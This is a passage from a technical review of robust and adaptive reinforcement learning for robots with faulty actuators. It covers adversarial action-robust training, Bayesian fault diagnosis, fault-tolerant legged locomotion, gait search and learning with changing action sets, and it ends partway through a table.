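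They tuned it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and updated the agent between 2 and 20 times for each update of the adversary. They ran training five times with each setting, then tested every final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, on robots with masses not used in training. The probabilistic criterion worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy criterion gave erratic results, and slight changes in the settings could alter them radically.

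They then fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 for both criteria and tested on other simulated robots, varying the mass and the probability that a random action replaced the chosen one. Both methods beat DDPG in most environments, including when there were no disturbances.

That last result is surprising, since a policy trained to withstand disturbances should normally perform somewhat worse when there are none. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, meaning that it keeps the agent from fitting its training conditions too closely. To test this, they kept the robust update rule but trained agents on data collected without the adversary's interference. Most of the improvement remained under the noisy criterion, but it disappeared under the probabilistic criterion, so there the agent also needed to experience the interference. The interference seems to help the agent explore,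 because agents trained with it beat DDPG even without any other exploration noise.

Two other results fit the theory less well. The probabilistic method did worse than DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum, possibly because an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the task impossible. Training the adversary more than the agent made the results worse, although in theory it shouldn't matter for the probabilistic criterion which of the two gets more updates.

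Later tests were much less favourable. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared both criteria with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, using at least ten training runs per method. The table gives average returns with no disturbance and under an attack that shifts each action, within a limit, to the one with the lowest estimated value. It shows whichever of Tessler and colleagues' two criteria scored higher.

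| Simulated robot | TD3, undisturbed | Tessler and colleagues, undisturbed | Nie and colleagues, undisturbed | TD3, attacked | Tessler and colleagues, attacked | Nie and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 | 1,110 | 2,381 | 2,554 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 | 1,938 | 2,389 | 4,006 |
| Ant | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 | 3,435 | 184 | 4,928 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 | 5,984 | 1,323 | 7,786 |

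On Hopper and Walker2d, the older methods trade some ordinary performance for better performance under attack. On Ant and HalfCheetah, they lose about 85 per cent of the undisturbed return and are also far worse than TD3 under attack. A more cautious policy would not explain losses in both conditions, so the training probably failed. A competitor ran these tests, and better tuning of the older methods might have changed the results. Still, they show that the gains of 2019 are not guaranteed with a stronger baseline.

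The method of Nie and colleagues doesn't train an adversary at all. It assumes that a disturbance can shift each component of an action by at most $\epsilon$, and builds the worst shift into the target for the action values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\!\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} E_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q(s', a' + \delta)\right]$$

The program searches for the worst $\delta$ by following the slope of the value estimate. It also keeps a second, ordinary set of values and trains the policy on a weighted mixture of the two. When the two sets would change the policy in conflicting directions, the program removes the conflicting part of each change. Without this step, the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah fell from 12,088 to 10,458.

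This method also beat TD3 in undisturbed tests, which gives some support to the idea that action robustness regularises learning. Adding random noise to the actions during training also raised the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah, to 11,167, but slightly lowered it on the other three robots.

### Excess caution

A policy optimized for the worst case may never do anything useful. Suppose a robot can make a delivery worth 30 by crossing a five-step bridge with a drop on each side, while not moving is worth 0. With a 5 per cent misfire rate, crossing is worth about −4 if the misfires are adversarial, so a robust policy keeps the robot where it is. If the misfires are random, half of them are harmless and crossing is worth about 9 or 10.

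In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) show the same thing in a gridworld where an adversary alters the transitions. The standard robust planner avoids the path to the goal altogether. They attribute this kind of caution to rectangular uncertainty sets, which let the adversary choose its worst disturbance separately at every point and so allow very damaging attacks.

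They weaken the adversary where it would otherwise make the task hopeless. In every state, it must leave the agent able to recover a fixed share of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal return. If the agent could normally get a return of 10 and the full-strength adversary would reduce that to 0, a share of 0.3 means that the agent must still be able to get at least 3. With that share, the planner in the gridworld reaches the goal.

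This is roughly like weighting the worst case at 70 per cent and the normal case at 30 per cent. On the loading dock, it would raise the misfire rate at which the robot takes the detour from about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

Schott and colleagues also trained neural networks this way, and a share of 0.6 gave the best results across a range of disturbance strengths. Networks trained against an adversary of constant strength did well mainly at that strength. But these experiments disturbed the simulated robot's observations, not its actions, so it is still unclear how well the approach would work for faulty actuators.

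Another way to reduce caution is to use what is known about how likely each fault is. *Distributionally robust* MDPs assume that the transition function comes from some probability distribution and guard against the worst distribution in a set. Xu and colleagues report that this tends to give less conservative policies. A designer with repair records for a hundred robots could use them to estimate how likely each fault is, whereas an ordinary robust MDP would use only the worst case in the records.

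### Choosing α

Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that their criteria need only one number, $\alpha$. This number can differ from the misfire rate. If the robot on the loading dock misfires at random 2 per cent of the time, the corresponding $\alpha$ is only about 0.5 per cent, because only a quarter of the misfires push the robot over the edge.

No single conversion works everywhere, either. On the bridge, half of the random misfires are dangerous instead of a quarter, and in an open room none are. Tessler and colleagues mention that $\alpha$ could vary with the state, which would solve this, but the designer would then have to supply a value for every state.

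In their own experiments, they tuned $\alpha$. The values that worked best on Hopper were those that gave good performance at unfamiliar masses, and there is no reason to read them as an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of commands fail. Tuning $\alpha$ this way is reasonable if the tests resemble the faults the robot will meet. But the worst-case guarantee then applies to an adversary nobody expects to face, so evidence of how the policy behaves under real faults has to come from the tests.

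### Faults that persist

The probabilistic criterion assumes that misfires occur independently at each step, whereas a broken motor stays broken. This difference can change which route is best even if the average failure rate is the same. If 1 per cent of commands independently misfire towards the edge of the dock, 4.9 per cent of trips on the short path end in a fall and the detour is better. If instead one robot in a hundred has a motor that always veers towards the edge and the rest are sound, only 1 per cent of first trips end in a fall. The short path then has an average cost of about 6, and the detour wastes three steps per trip.

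The probabilistic criterion can't represent the worn motor. That motor turns (1, 1) into (0.6, 1) every time, and an adversary can do this only if $\alpha = 1$, which leaves the agent with no influence.

The noisy criterion does better because, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can turn (1, 1) into (0.6, 1) at every step by choosing (−1, 1). But it can also weaken the right motor, or switch between the two motors, so the policy has to prepare for a robot that curves left on one step and right on the next, although the real one only curves left. Representing a seized wheel requires $\alpha = 0.5$, which also lets the adversary cancel any command to both wheels. In the worst case, the robot then never moves, whatever its policy.

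A designer can instead require the same fault to apply everywhere, although the worst case is then harder to find. Schott and colleagues describe earlier work that looks for the worst single setting of the whole environment, such as one motor strength for an entire episode. Xu and colleagues describe uncertainty sets that serve the same purpose by linking the transitions in different states.

Some experimental evidence also favours the simpler criteria. Tessler and colleagues tested policies on robots whose mass had been changed for the whole episode. Policies trained against brief interruptions still outperformed DDPG in most environments. However, extra mass affects a robot's movements fairly evenly, and Tessler and colleagues didn't test a locked joint or a dead motor.

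Even with a perfectly chosen uncertainty set, a fixed policy that reacts only to the current state has to send the same commands to a sound motor and a worn one. It can't use a test like the trial turn that reveals swapped turns, because it doesn't remember the result.

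## Detecting a damaged actuator and adapting to it

An adaptive policy uses the results of earlier commands to choose later ones. It can therefore drive a sound motor normally and compensate for a worn one, but it first has to determine which it is controlling. The robot's sensors usually don't measure a lasting fault directly, so the policy has to infer the fault by comparing commands with their effects.

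### Inferring a weak motor

Suppose that 1 per cent of motors run at half strength. A full command moves the robot 1.0 on average if the motor is healthy and 0.5 if it is weak. Individual movements follow a normal distribution around those averages, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot sends a full command and moves 0.6. How far this should change its belief depends on how likely the reading is under each hypothesis:

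$$\frac{p(0.6 \mid \text{weak})}{p(0.6 \mid \text{healthy})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(0.6-1.0)^2 - (0.6-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right) = e^{1.875} \approx 6.5$$

The reading multiplies the odds of a weak motor by 6.5, from 1:99 to 6.5:99, which is a probability of about 6 per cent. The reading fits a weak motor much better than a healthy one, but weak motors are so rare that a healthy motor with an unusually low reading is still the more likely explanation. If the next three commands also move the robot 0.6, the probability of a weak motor rises to about 30, then 74, then 95 per cent.

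This calculation assumes that the motor's condition never changes, which makes an agent slow to notice a new fault. After ten readings of 1.0, the agent's estimated probability of a fault would be extremely low. If the motor then lost half its strength, it would take about ten readings of 0.5 just to bring that probability back to 1 per cent. If the agent instead allows a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown before each command, the probability never falls much below 1 per cent, and two readings of 0.5 raise it to about 85 per cent. Controllers that read only a short window of recent observations get a similar benefit, because old evidence drops out of the window.

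### Testing a joint on purpose

A joint that the robot doesn't use gives no evidence about its condition. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* writes the executed action for joint $j$ as $\tilde a_j = h_j a_j$, where $h_j$ is the joint's health, from 0 to 1. If the command $a_j$ is zero, the executed action is zero whatever the value of $h_j$.

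If the noise stays the same, the evidence a command gives about a fault grows with the square of the command's size. When a motor is weak, it takes on average two or three full commands to raise the probability of a fault from 1 to 95 per cent, about ten commands at half size and about 240 at a tenth. Smaller commands suit a motor whose strength varies randomly, but they make a lasting fault harder to find.

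Deliberately testing a joint, or *probing*, takes time but can improve later decisions. On the loading dock, the short path has a penalty of 5, the detour 9 and a fall 100. Suppose that a weak left motor would certainly steer the robot over the edge on the short path, that the detour is safe with either motor, and that a few test pushes in the open add a total penalty of 1 and show for certain whether the motor is weak. If the probability of a weak motor is $p$, the expected penalty is $5 + 100p$ for the short path and 9 for the detour. Testing first gives $1 + 5(1-p) + 9p = 6 + 4p$, which is the lowest of the three when $p$ is between about 1 and 75 per cent. Below that range, the fault is too unlikely to justify a test, and above it, the robot does better to take the detour without testing.

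With many possible faults, the robot also has to choose which test to run. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) describes a controller that chooses commands for which different faults would produce clearly different sensor readings. The ideal command would separate the true fault from all the others, but the controller doesn't know which fault that is. A command can also make the predicted readings for one pair of faults very different while leaving those for another pair, perhaps including the true fault, almost identical. The controller maximises an averaged distance between pairs of predictions. If the permitted commands are varied enough, this meets a condition that is necessary for reliable identification but doesn't guarantee that the robot will eventually identify the fault.

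A walking robot gets much of its evidence about actuator faults without special tests, because every stride moves its leg joints. A robot arm that rarely turns its wrist might not detect a fault there until a task requires the wrist.

### One policy trained on many faults

The simplest way to prepare a policy for damage is to damage the simulated robot at random during training. The policy then learns to perform well on average across those faults rather than under the worst one.

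The joint-health paper tests how much this training achieves alone. It compares a policy trained on healthy robots with two policies trained on robots with the same weakened joints. One of those two also received an estimate of each joint's health from HealthNet, a network that reads the last ten observations and commands. HealthNet can learn by comparing its estimates with the true health, which is known in simulation. In the tests, up to eight of the 12 joints were damaged on Go2, a four-legged robot, and on Cassie, a two-legged one. Each damaged joint had 70, 50, 30 or 0 per cent of its normal effect. The table gives selected results, averaged over three training runs.

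| Task with damaged joints | Trained without faults | Trained with faults | Trained with faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, running (return) | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground (return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking a cube (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Robot arm, picking up an object (success) | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

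Experience of faults helped a little on most tasks, but the health estimates helped much more. However, the second policy also lacked the ten-step history that HealthNet reads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating health. A policy with that history but no health labels would have been a better comparison. The paper does show that more detailed health estimates improve performance. A version given one health score for the whole robot reached 82 per cent of the full method's performance, while a version without any score reached 75 per cent.

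All of these tests ran in simulation, and the "disabled" joints on Go2 and Cassie were probably easier to compensate for than dead motors. On those robots, the policy's commands are offsets from a default joint position, so multiplying them by a health of zero holds the joint in that position. A real motor without power would let the joint swing freely.

### Reconstructing the fault from recent history

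Many recent methods use *privileged information*, which the simulator provides during training but the real robot never receives. In 2021 Kumar and colleagues introduced a well-known example, Rapid Motor Adaptation. It trains a policy that takes the hidden physical conditions as input, then trains another network to estimate them from the robot's recent history.

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-stage version for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In each training episode, one randomly chosen joint loses torque at a random moment. Early in training, the joint keeps a quarter of its torque, and the simulator lowers this fraction in small steps towards zero as the policy improves.

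Training uses two networks. The *critic*, which estimates how well the policy is doing, receives the identity of the faulty joint, the joint velocities, the motor torques and the foot contacts. It compresses this information into 32 numbers. The *actor*, which controls the robot, has to reproduce those numbers from its last three observations, which span 40 milliseconds. After training, the robot needs only the actor.

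Removing either the history or the requirement to match the critic's numbers left the method's reward further from that of an oracle given the fault. Gravina and colleagues then tested each policy on 1,024 simulated robots that lost power in one joint after five seconds. Knee faults were generally the hardest.

Most of the benefit of a history came from adding a second observation, and longer histories of up to seven observations added little. Part of that benefit may have nothing to do with faults, because the actor has no direct measurement of joint velocity and can estimate it from two successive joint positions. The result therefore doesn't show that a robot can recognise a fault from two observations.

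The policy can also change how often the robot steps. Gravina and colleagues argue that a heavy robot can't rely on the very quick corrections that keep smaller ones from falling. After a simulated knee failure, their policy and one that couldn't adjust step frequency both switched to walking on three legs, but their policy stepped more regularly. In a demonstration on the real Kyon, the robot kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee suddenly lost power, but they don't give a success rate or a baseline. In simulation, the policy also handled stairs and ramps of up to 13 degrees.

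In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to estimate physical properties, such as each joint's range and the mass of the robot's trunk, from a short history. The network passes these estimates to a walking policy trained with the true values. The team also tried a version that predicts the policy's internal summary of these properties.

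Their network uses the last 20 observations and commands, which span 0.4 seconds. Its estimates settle within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change, by which time the window no longer contains data from before the change. Estimates were most accurate with windows of about 50 steps, so a designer has to balance accuracy against speed and the amount of computation.

In simulation, this approach clearly outperformed a policy that mapped the same kind of history directly to actions. A real Go2 walked steadily with one leg fully locked, and with a 5 kg payload, where non-adaptive policies failed. Li and colleagues imposed the joint limits through the robot's control software, so these trials didn't involve broken hardware.

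### Diagnosis and specialised controllers

*FT-WBC* adds an explicit fault detector to a Go2 that carries a robot arm. The detector reads the last five observations and estimates the probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty. In a simulated test that damaged a different joint every second, it identified the newly damaged joint in about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps.

The leg policy and a module that adjusts the robot's posture both receive these probabilities. When the arm reaches for something low and to the front left, the body normally leans that way, which is dangerous if the front left leg is weak. In one test, that leg's calf joint had a quarter of its torque left, and the module lowered the leg's share of the robot's weight from 30 to 20 per cent while the arm kept its target.

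The policy trained only on weakened motors, usually with all three joints of one leg at a quarter of their normal torque or less. The tests damaged one joint at a time. The table shows how often the simulated robot finished without falling, averaged over six joints. The baseline, Robo-Duet, controls the same kind of robot but has no special provision for faults.

| Controller | One tenth of normal torque | No torque | Locked joint (not in training) |
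|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Duet | 38% | 29% | 56% |
| Without the fault estimate for the legs | 68% | 53% | 76% |
| Without the posture module | 90% | 70% | 87% |
| Full system | 92% | 81% | 91% |

With locked joints, the full system also missed its target walking speed of 0.4 metres per second by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.33 for Robo-Duet.

The real robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table at one of three heights. In 60 trials for each kind of fault, it completed the task 53 times with a weakened joint, 47 times with a dead one and 39 times with a locked one. It stayed upright in 59, 55 and 50 of those trials, respectively. The trials didn't include a baseline. In the illustrated trials, the locked joint was in the calf, while the weakened joint was in the hip or thigh. Calf faults were the hardest in simulation, so the lower score for locked joints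 may partly reflect which joint was damaged.

A robot can also use the diagnosis to choose between separate controllers. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* trains four "experts" for a Go2: one for a healthy robot, one for a dead front left leg, one for a dead hind left leg and one for two dead hind legs. The experts share a network that processes the observations, and the fault detector activates one expert at a time.

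The baseline was a single network trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. In tests on 8,192 simulated robots, the experts performed about as well as the baseline without faults and better than it with faults. The gap was widest when two hind legs were dead and the robot had to drag its body. The smallest experts, with 32 units per layer, performed about as well as a single network with 128 units per layer. This comparison counts only the expert in use, and the four experts together have more parameters.

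A real Go2 crossed rocky ground with all its legs working and again without its left hind leg. Without either hind leg, it pulled itself across flat ground. The paper presents these runs as a demonstration and gives no trial counts. It also doesn't report how often the detector chose the right expert, which matters because an expert for the wrong fault could make a fall more likely.

Choosing a single expert also ignores uncertainty in the diagnosis. In the earlier example, the probability of a weak motor was 30 per cent after two low readings, so a system that follows the most likely diagnosis would still use the controller for a healthy robot. *FT-WBC* passes the probabilities to its leg policy, which can then compensate gradually.

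Training separate experts takes more computation as the list of faults grows, because each expert learns only from simulated robots with its own fault. The paper's training runs used more than 16,384 robots in parallel to give each expert about 4,096. A Go2 has 12 leg joints, so two of them can fail together in 66 ways.

### Explicit diagnosis or implicit inference

A diagnosis based on the robot's history adds no information to that history, so in principle a policy with the same history and enough training could act just as well without an explicit diagnosis. The experiments suggest that training on reward alone often fails to produce such a policy.

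*FT-WBC* gives the best evidence of this. Its leg policy always receives the last 30 observations, while the fault detector uses only the last five. Removing the detector's output therefore took no information away from the leg policy, and the posture module still received the true fault, yet survival with a dead joint fell from 81 to 53 per cent. The direct comparison by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They add that policies without an explicit estimate typically need several seconds of history.

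Gravina and colleagues' method falls between the two. The actor does not output which joint is faulty, but during training it has to match numbers that the critic computed with knowledge of the fault. Removing this requirement lowered the reward. The benefit seems to come from training the actor directly on information about the hidden fault, and the robot may not need to produce a diagnosis that a person can read.

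A technician can also act on a readable diagnosis, engineers can measure its accuracy separately, and another part of the robot can use it, as the posture module does. But the diagnosis can include only what its designers put into the labels. The *FT-WBC* detector learns from labels that show whether a joint is healthy or faulty, but not how severe the fault is. HealthNet's scores do indicate severity, but they cannot describe a joint that responds late, except perhaps as a weak one.

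### Searching for a new way to walk

Older methods look for a new behaviour after the damage. In 2015 Cully and colleagues introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, which prepares a library of behaviours in advance. The damaged robot tries a few of them and uses each result to predict which to try next. In 2018 Nagabandi and colleagues used meta-learning to train a model that can adjust quickly to new data. Their system could update the model while running and adapt to a missing leg.

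Search needs much more time than the history-based methods. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studies a simulated six-legged robot that can choose from 24 gaits and has up to ten trials of at most 2.25 seconds each. Each new trial starts where the last one ended, so a bad gait can leave the robot badly placed for the next.

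A gait that works for a second may also fail later. Kim's method therefore runs the gaits for longer in advance on simulated damaged robots and learns to predict how well each one keeps working. After damage, it scores gaits lower if their predicted performance is uncertain and uses short trials to correct the predictions.

In 108 tests with amputated, broken or locked legs, the final gait scored 0.106 higher than with a baseline inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability. Very poor final gaits were 28 percentage points less common.

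But the method scored only 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its default gait. The baseline search therefore did slightly worse on average than not adapting, and its final gaits were very poor about ten percentage points more often. Kim points out that this baseline doesn't reproduce the original method, so the result doesn't refute Cully and colleagues. It does show that relying on short trials can lead a damaged robot to replace a usable gait with a worse one. Even with the new method, scores remained low after amputations and fractures.

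Search has had some success on real robots. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) has a robot learn its own library of skills, then searches the library with Cully and colleagues' method. After damage to its back left leg, the robot recovered within eight trials. When an entire leg failed, a rival method that stays closer to the best behaviour known did better.

Results of this kind depend on how many trials a researcher allows and which kinds of damage the average includes. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) proposes a benchmark for soft robots that standardizes both. Each method gets nine complete trials on an unfamiliar body with a new actuator failure, and no prepared library. Its score for each body is the worse of its results on two damage patterns, so a good result on an easy pattern can't offset a failure on a harder one. The robot can always return to its original gait, a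 precaution that would have helped the baseline in Kim's tests.

### Learning what each command does

In *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023) have the agent learn what its commands do instead of identifying faults. The agent moves through simulated rooms with three "move" commands, 12 "turn" commands and one to end the task. It starts each episode without information about what any of the move and turn commands do. After trying one, it compares the camera images from before and after and stores a summary of the change, called an *embedding*, for that command. It updates the embedding each time it uses the command again.

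An ordinary policy network has separate weights for each command, so it learns during training that, for example, the fifth output means "turn 30 degrees". Zeng and colleagues use a network that applies the same weights to every embedding and ignores their order, so it can choose a command only by its observed effect. If someone swaps the robot's left and right turns, the agent discovers the swap by trying the commands and needs no further training.

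The training episodes changed each move by up to 5 centimetres and each turn by up to 15 degrees. The tests added up to 40 centimetres to each move and up to 180 degrees to each turn. The new agent's success rate stayed roughly constant across the altered turns, while those of the other methods, including meta-learning and Rapid Motor Adaptation, dropped sharply. The new agent's success rate fell only when the moves became much longer.

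In another test, all the left turns or all the right turns stopped working. When the goal was a given point in the room, the new agent reached it in 96 per cent of episodes without left turns and 98 per cent without right turns. No other method exceeded 30 per cent. When the goal was to find an object, the new agent succeeded in 31 and 39 per cent of episodes, and the other methods in at most 19 and 26 per cent.

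Zeng and colleagues write that the agent quickly learns not to use a disabled command more than once, but it managed this in only 12 to 18 per cent of the point-navigation episodes. It did learn to rely on disabled commands less, using them an average of 16 to 28 times per episode, compared with 83 to 96 times for the other methods.

In 20 trials with a real robot, the agent found the object 65 per cent of the time. An ordinary agent trained on the same small changes found it 30 per cent of the time, and one trained without them found it 25 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues produced the changes by altering the commands in software. The trials are few, but they show that the method can work with real camera images.

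An agent that learns every command from scratch can't know what a command does until it has tried it, which is acceptable in an ordinary room but dangerous beside a drop. A robot would be safer if it started from what its commands normally do and revised that as evidence came in, as in the calculation for the weak motor. However, it would then need some way to recognise that a familiar command had changed.

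### Faults outside the training range

The main objection to these methods is that they prepare for faults someone anticipated, while real machines also break in other ways. In the weak-motor example, suppose that the motor is nearly dead and a full command moves the robot only 0.1. The agent's model includes only healthy and half-strength motors, and this reading is about 3,400 times as likely from a half-strength motor as from a healthy one. The agent therefore raises its probability of a half-strength motor from 1 to 97 per cent, and after a second such reading it assigns near certainty to this wrong diagnosis.

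The agent could notice its mistake by checking how well its favoured explanation fits the readings. A half-strength motor would produce a reading of 0.1 or less only about 2 per cent of the time, and two such readings in a row about once in 2,000 pairs. But a detector that only chooses among known faults doesn't make this check.

Several of the experiments include some condition that was absent from training, but the new conditions are often milder or more familiar than they seem:

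- In *FT-WBC*, the locked joints were new to the policy, but they were also easier. Robo-Duet survived 56 per cent of the tests with locked joints and only 29 per cent with dead ones. The full system's 91 per cent therefore shows that it can handle one new fault, but not a harder one.
- In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, most of the altered turns were new to the command but not to the agent. The turn commands are 30 degrees apart, and training varied each by up to 15 degrees either way, which covers the whole circle. A disabled turn also has much the same effect as the command to turn by 0 degrees, which was in the training set. The longer moves did go beyond the training range, and the largest of these lowered the success rate.
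- Kim damaged legs that had been intact in the preparatory runs, and used floors slightly more and less slippery than before. The types of damage were the same, however, and the method uses the robot's symmetry to treat one leg like another.
- Li and colleagues tried some payloads in simulation slightly beyond those in the training data. The 5 kg payload on the real robot was within the range of up to 7 kg on which the walking policy had trained.

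The other papers provide even less evidence. Gravina and colleagues tested on new stairs and slopes, but with the same kind of fault as in training. The mixture-of-experts paper tested its four experts on the same four conditions it had trained them on. The joint-health paper leaves locked joints, delayed responses and faults that change over time to future work.

These results support using adaptive methods for faults that resemble the training faults, including some that differ in strength or location. They provide little evidence about several kinds of fault occurring together. They also provide little evidence about hardware that breaks in use, because researchers created the faults through software in the real-robot tests where the method is reported.

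Search depends less on a correct diagnosis, because gaits are chosen by measuring how the robot actually moves. A designer could therefore use history-based adaptation for familiar faults and switch to search, or stop the robot, when no known fault fits the data. More search trials won't help, however, if every gait in the library needs the leg that has broken off.

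## Learning when actions are added or removed

A robot's action set changes when the robot loses a leg and has to stop using some commands, or gets a new gripper and has to start using new ones. Most learning algorithms treat the action set as fixed.

### Why a standard policy ignores a new action

The delivery robot's policy has no output for closing the gripper, and a table of action values would have no column for it. The designer can add either one, but its initial values are arbitrary and become useful only after the robot has tried the command in many states.

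Random exploration provides these trials very slowly. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) uses a common rule to choose online adverts. The rule takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\epsilon$ and divides the remaining probability equally among the others. With 21 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each of the other 20 has a probability of 0.005, so the agent tries the new action about five times in 1,000 visits to a state. Five tries may be too few to judge it. If one user in ten would click on a new advert, there is a 59 per cent chance that the first five tries get no clicks.

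Actions that work only in combination take much longer to discover. If a gripper needs three "close" commands in a row to hold a parcel, random exploration produces that sequence about once in 8 million attempts.

The designer could instead start the new action's value estimates too high, so that the agent tries it in every state until the results bring the estimates down. But this can waste many episodes. Suppose the best familiar action is worth 10, the new one starts at 20, and trying it always ends the episode with no reward. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below 10 after seven tries in each state, so on a map with 100 states, the agent would fail 700 episodes testing one useless action.

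According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent's action set never has to change, because one can replace any sequence of action sets with their union and treat some actions as invalid at any given time. But an action that becomes valid still takes as long to learn as one that is newly added. For example, a robot with a gripper plugged into a spare port would need the same slow trials to discover what the gripper command does. To learn faster, it has to use what it knows about other actions.

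### Actions as points in a space

In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) propose a model in which experience with old actions can help with new ones. In a *lifelong MDP*, every action that exists or might exist is a point $e$ in a continuous space. A movement command's coordinates could be the distances it moves the robot forward and sideways, while a video tutorial's could be its topic, difficulty and length. New batches of actions sometimes arrive between episodes. The agent sees only their labels, such as "action 22", not their coordinates. Everything else stays the same, and the reward depends only on the state.

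The model assumes that nearby points have similar effects:

$$\lVert P(\cdot \mid s, e_i) - P(\cdot \mid s, e_j) \rVert_1 \le \rho\, \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_1 \quad \text{in every state } s$$

The left side adds up the differences in the probability of each next state. It is 0 if the two actions have identical effects and 2 if they never lead to the same state. The constant $\rho$ limits how quickly the effects can change with distance.

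An agent that lacks some actions then can't do much worse than one that has them all, as long as every missing action has a close substitute. After the $k$-th change, let $\epsilon_k$ be the largest distance from any point in the space to the nearest available action. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then

$$v^{*}(s_0) - v_k^{*}(s_0) \le \frac{\gamma \rho\, \epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, R_{\max}$$

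where $v^{*}$ is the value of the best policy with every action in the space and $v_k^{*}$ is the value of the best policy with the available ones. The published definition of $\epsilon_k$ covers only the gaps between available actions, but the proof needs the distance defined here. Otherwise, two nearly identical "left" commands would make $\epsilon_k$ tiny even if the robot had no way to turn right.

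The bound is loose. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, returns lie between −10 and 10. If $\rho\epsilon_k = 0.1$, using the nearest substitute moves at most 5 per cent of the probability to different next states, yet the bound on the loss is 9, almost half the full range. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises to 990, although no policy can lose more than 200.

If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, the bound eventually shrinks to zero. How long this takes depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, covering the space to within 0.1 along every axis takes five well-spaced actions in one dimension and 3,125 in five dimensions.

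### Learning where the actions are

The algorithm that Chandak and colleagues propose, LAICA, splits the policy into two parts. One part, $\beta$, looks at the state and picks a point in a learned space. The other, $\hat\phi$, turns that point into one of the available actions. When an action arrives, only $\hat\phi$ needs new parameters, so $\beta$ keeps what it has learned. After each change to the action set, LAICA goes through two steps:

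1. **Adaptation.** The agent takes random actions and records what they do. A helper network looks at the states before and after each action and outputs a point, and $\hat\phi$ has to work out from that point which action the agent took. Training the two networks together puts actions with similar effects close to each other. This step doesn't use rewards.
2. **Policy improvement.** With $\hat\phi$ fixed, a policy-gradient method trains $\beta$ to pick points that earn more reward.

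If an old command moves the robot 10 centimetres forward and a new one moves it 12, adaptation places them near each other. The new command is then a candidate wherever $\beta$ already picks points close to the old one. Choosing actions uniformly at random also gives the new command more trials. With 21 actions, the agent tries it about 48 times in 1,000 steps, and trials in any state help to place it. On a real robot, though, a long run of random actions could be dangerous.

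Errors in $\hat\phi$ add to the possible loss. If the transitions $\hat\phi$ produces differ from the intended ones by at most $\delta_k$, then $\rho\epsilon_k + \delta_k$ replaces $\rho\epsilon_k$ in the bound.

The paper tests LAICA in a maze with 256 actions and in two simulated recommendation systems, one for 1,498 video tutorials, built from 29 million logged clicks, and one for 1,843 tools in a media-editing program, built from 1.75 billion. The actions in each task were split randomly into five equal batches, and the agent started with one batch and received the others one at a time. One baseline learned from scratch after every change, and another kept its policy and added untrained outputs for the new actions. The better of two versions of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both baselines on all three tasks.

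LAICA was already ahead before the first new batch of actions arrived, so part of its advantage does not come from adapting to change. It learns faster even with a fixed action set because it can generalise between similar actions.

Dividing the actions at random also made the new ones very similar to the old ones. Each action in the maze switches on a subset of eight evenly spaced actuators. If the actuators are equally strong, opposite ones cancel out, so the 256 actions produce only 81 different movements. About half of the actions in the first new batch, and nearly nine in ten of those in the last, would then duplicate a movement the agent already had.

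### When an action disappears

Removing an action lowers the value of every state in which the agent was going to need it, so it can change what the agent should do long before it reaches those states. Removal still seems easier to handle than addition, because the policy can choose another action. Chandak and colleagues suggest that LAICA could pick the available action whose effect is most similar to the removed one's, though they didn't test this.

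Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, show this with two states, pictured here as two rooms. In room 1, the agent can stay or go to room 2, and earns 0.5 either way. In room 2, it can return to room 1 through the "down" exit, which earns nothing, or the "up" exit, which earns 1. "Down" is always available, but "up" is available on each visit with probability $p$.

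A planner that assumes "up" will always be available sends the agent to room 2 every time, although staying in room 1 is better when $p$ is below 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of starting in room 1 are:

| Probability that "up" is available | Planner's estimate | Actual value of its policy | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
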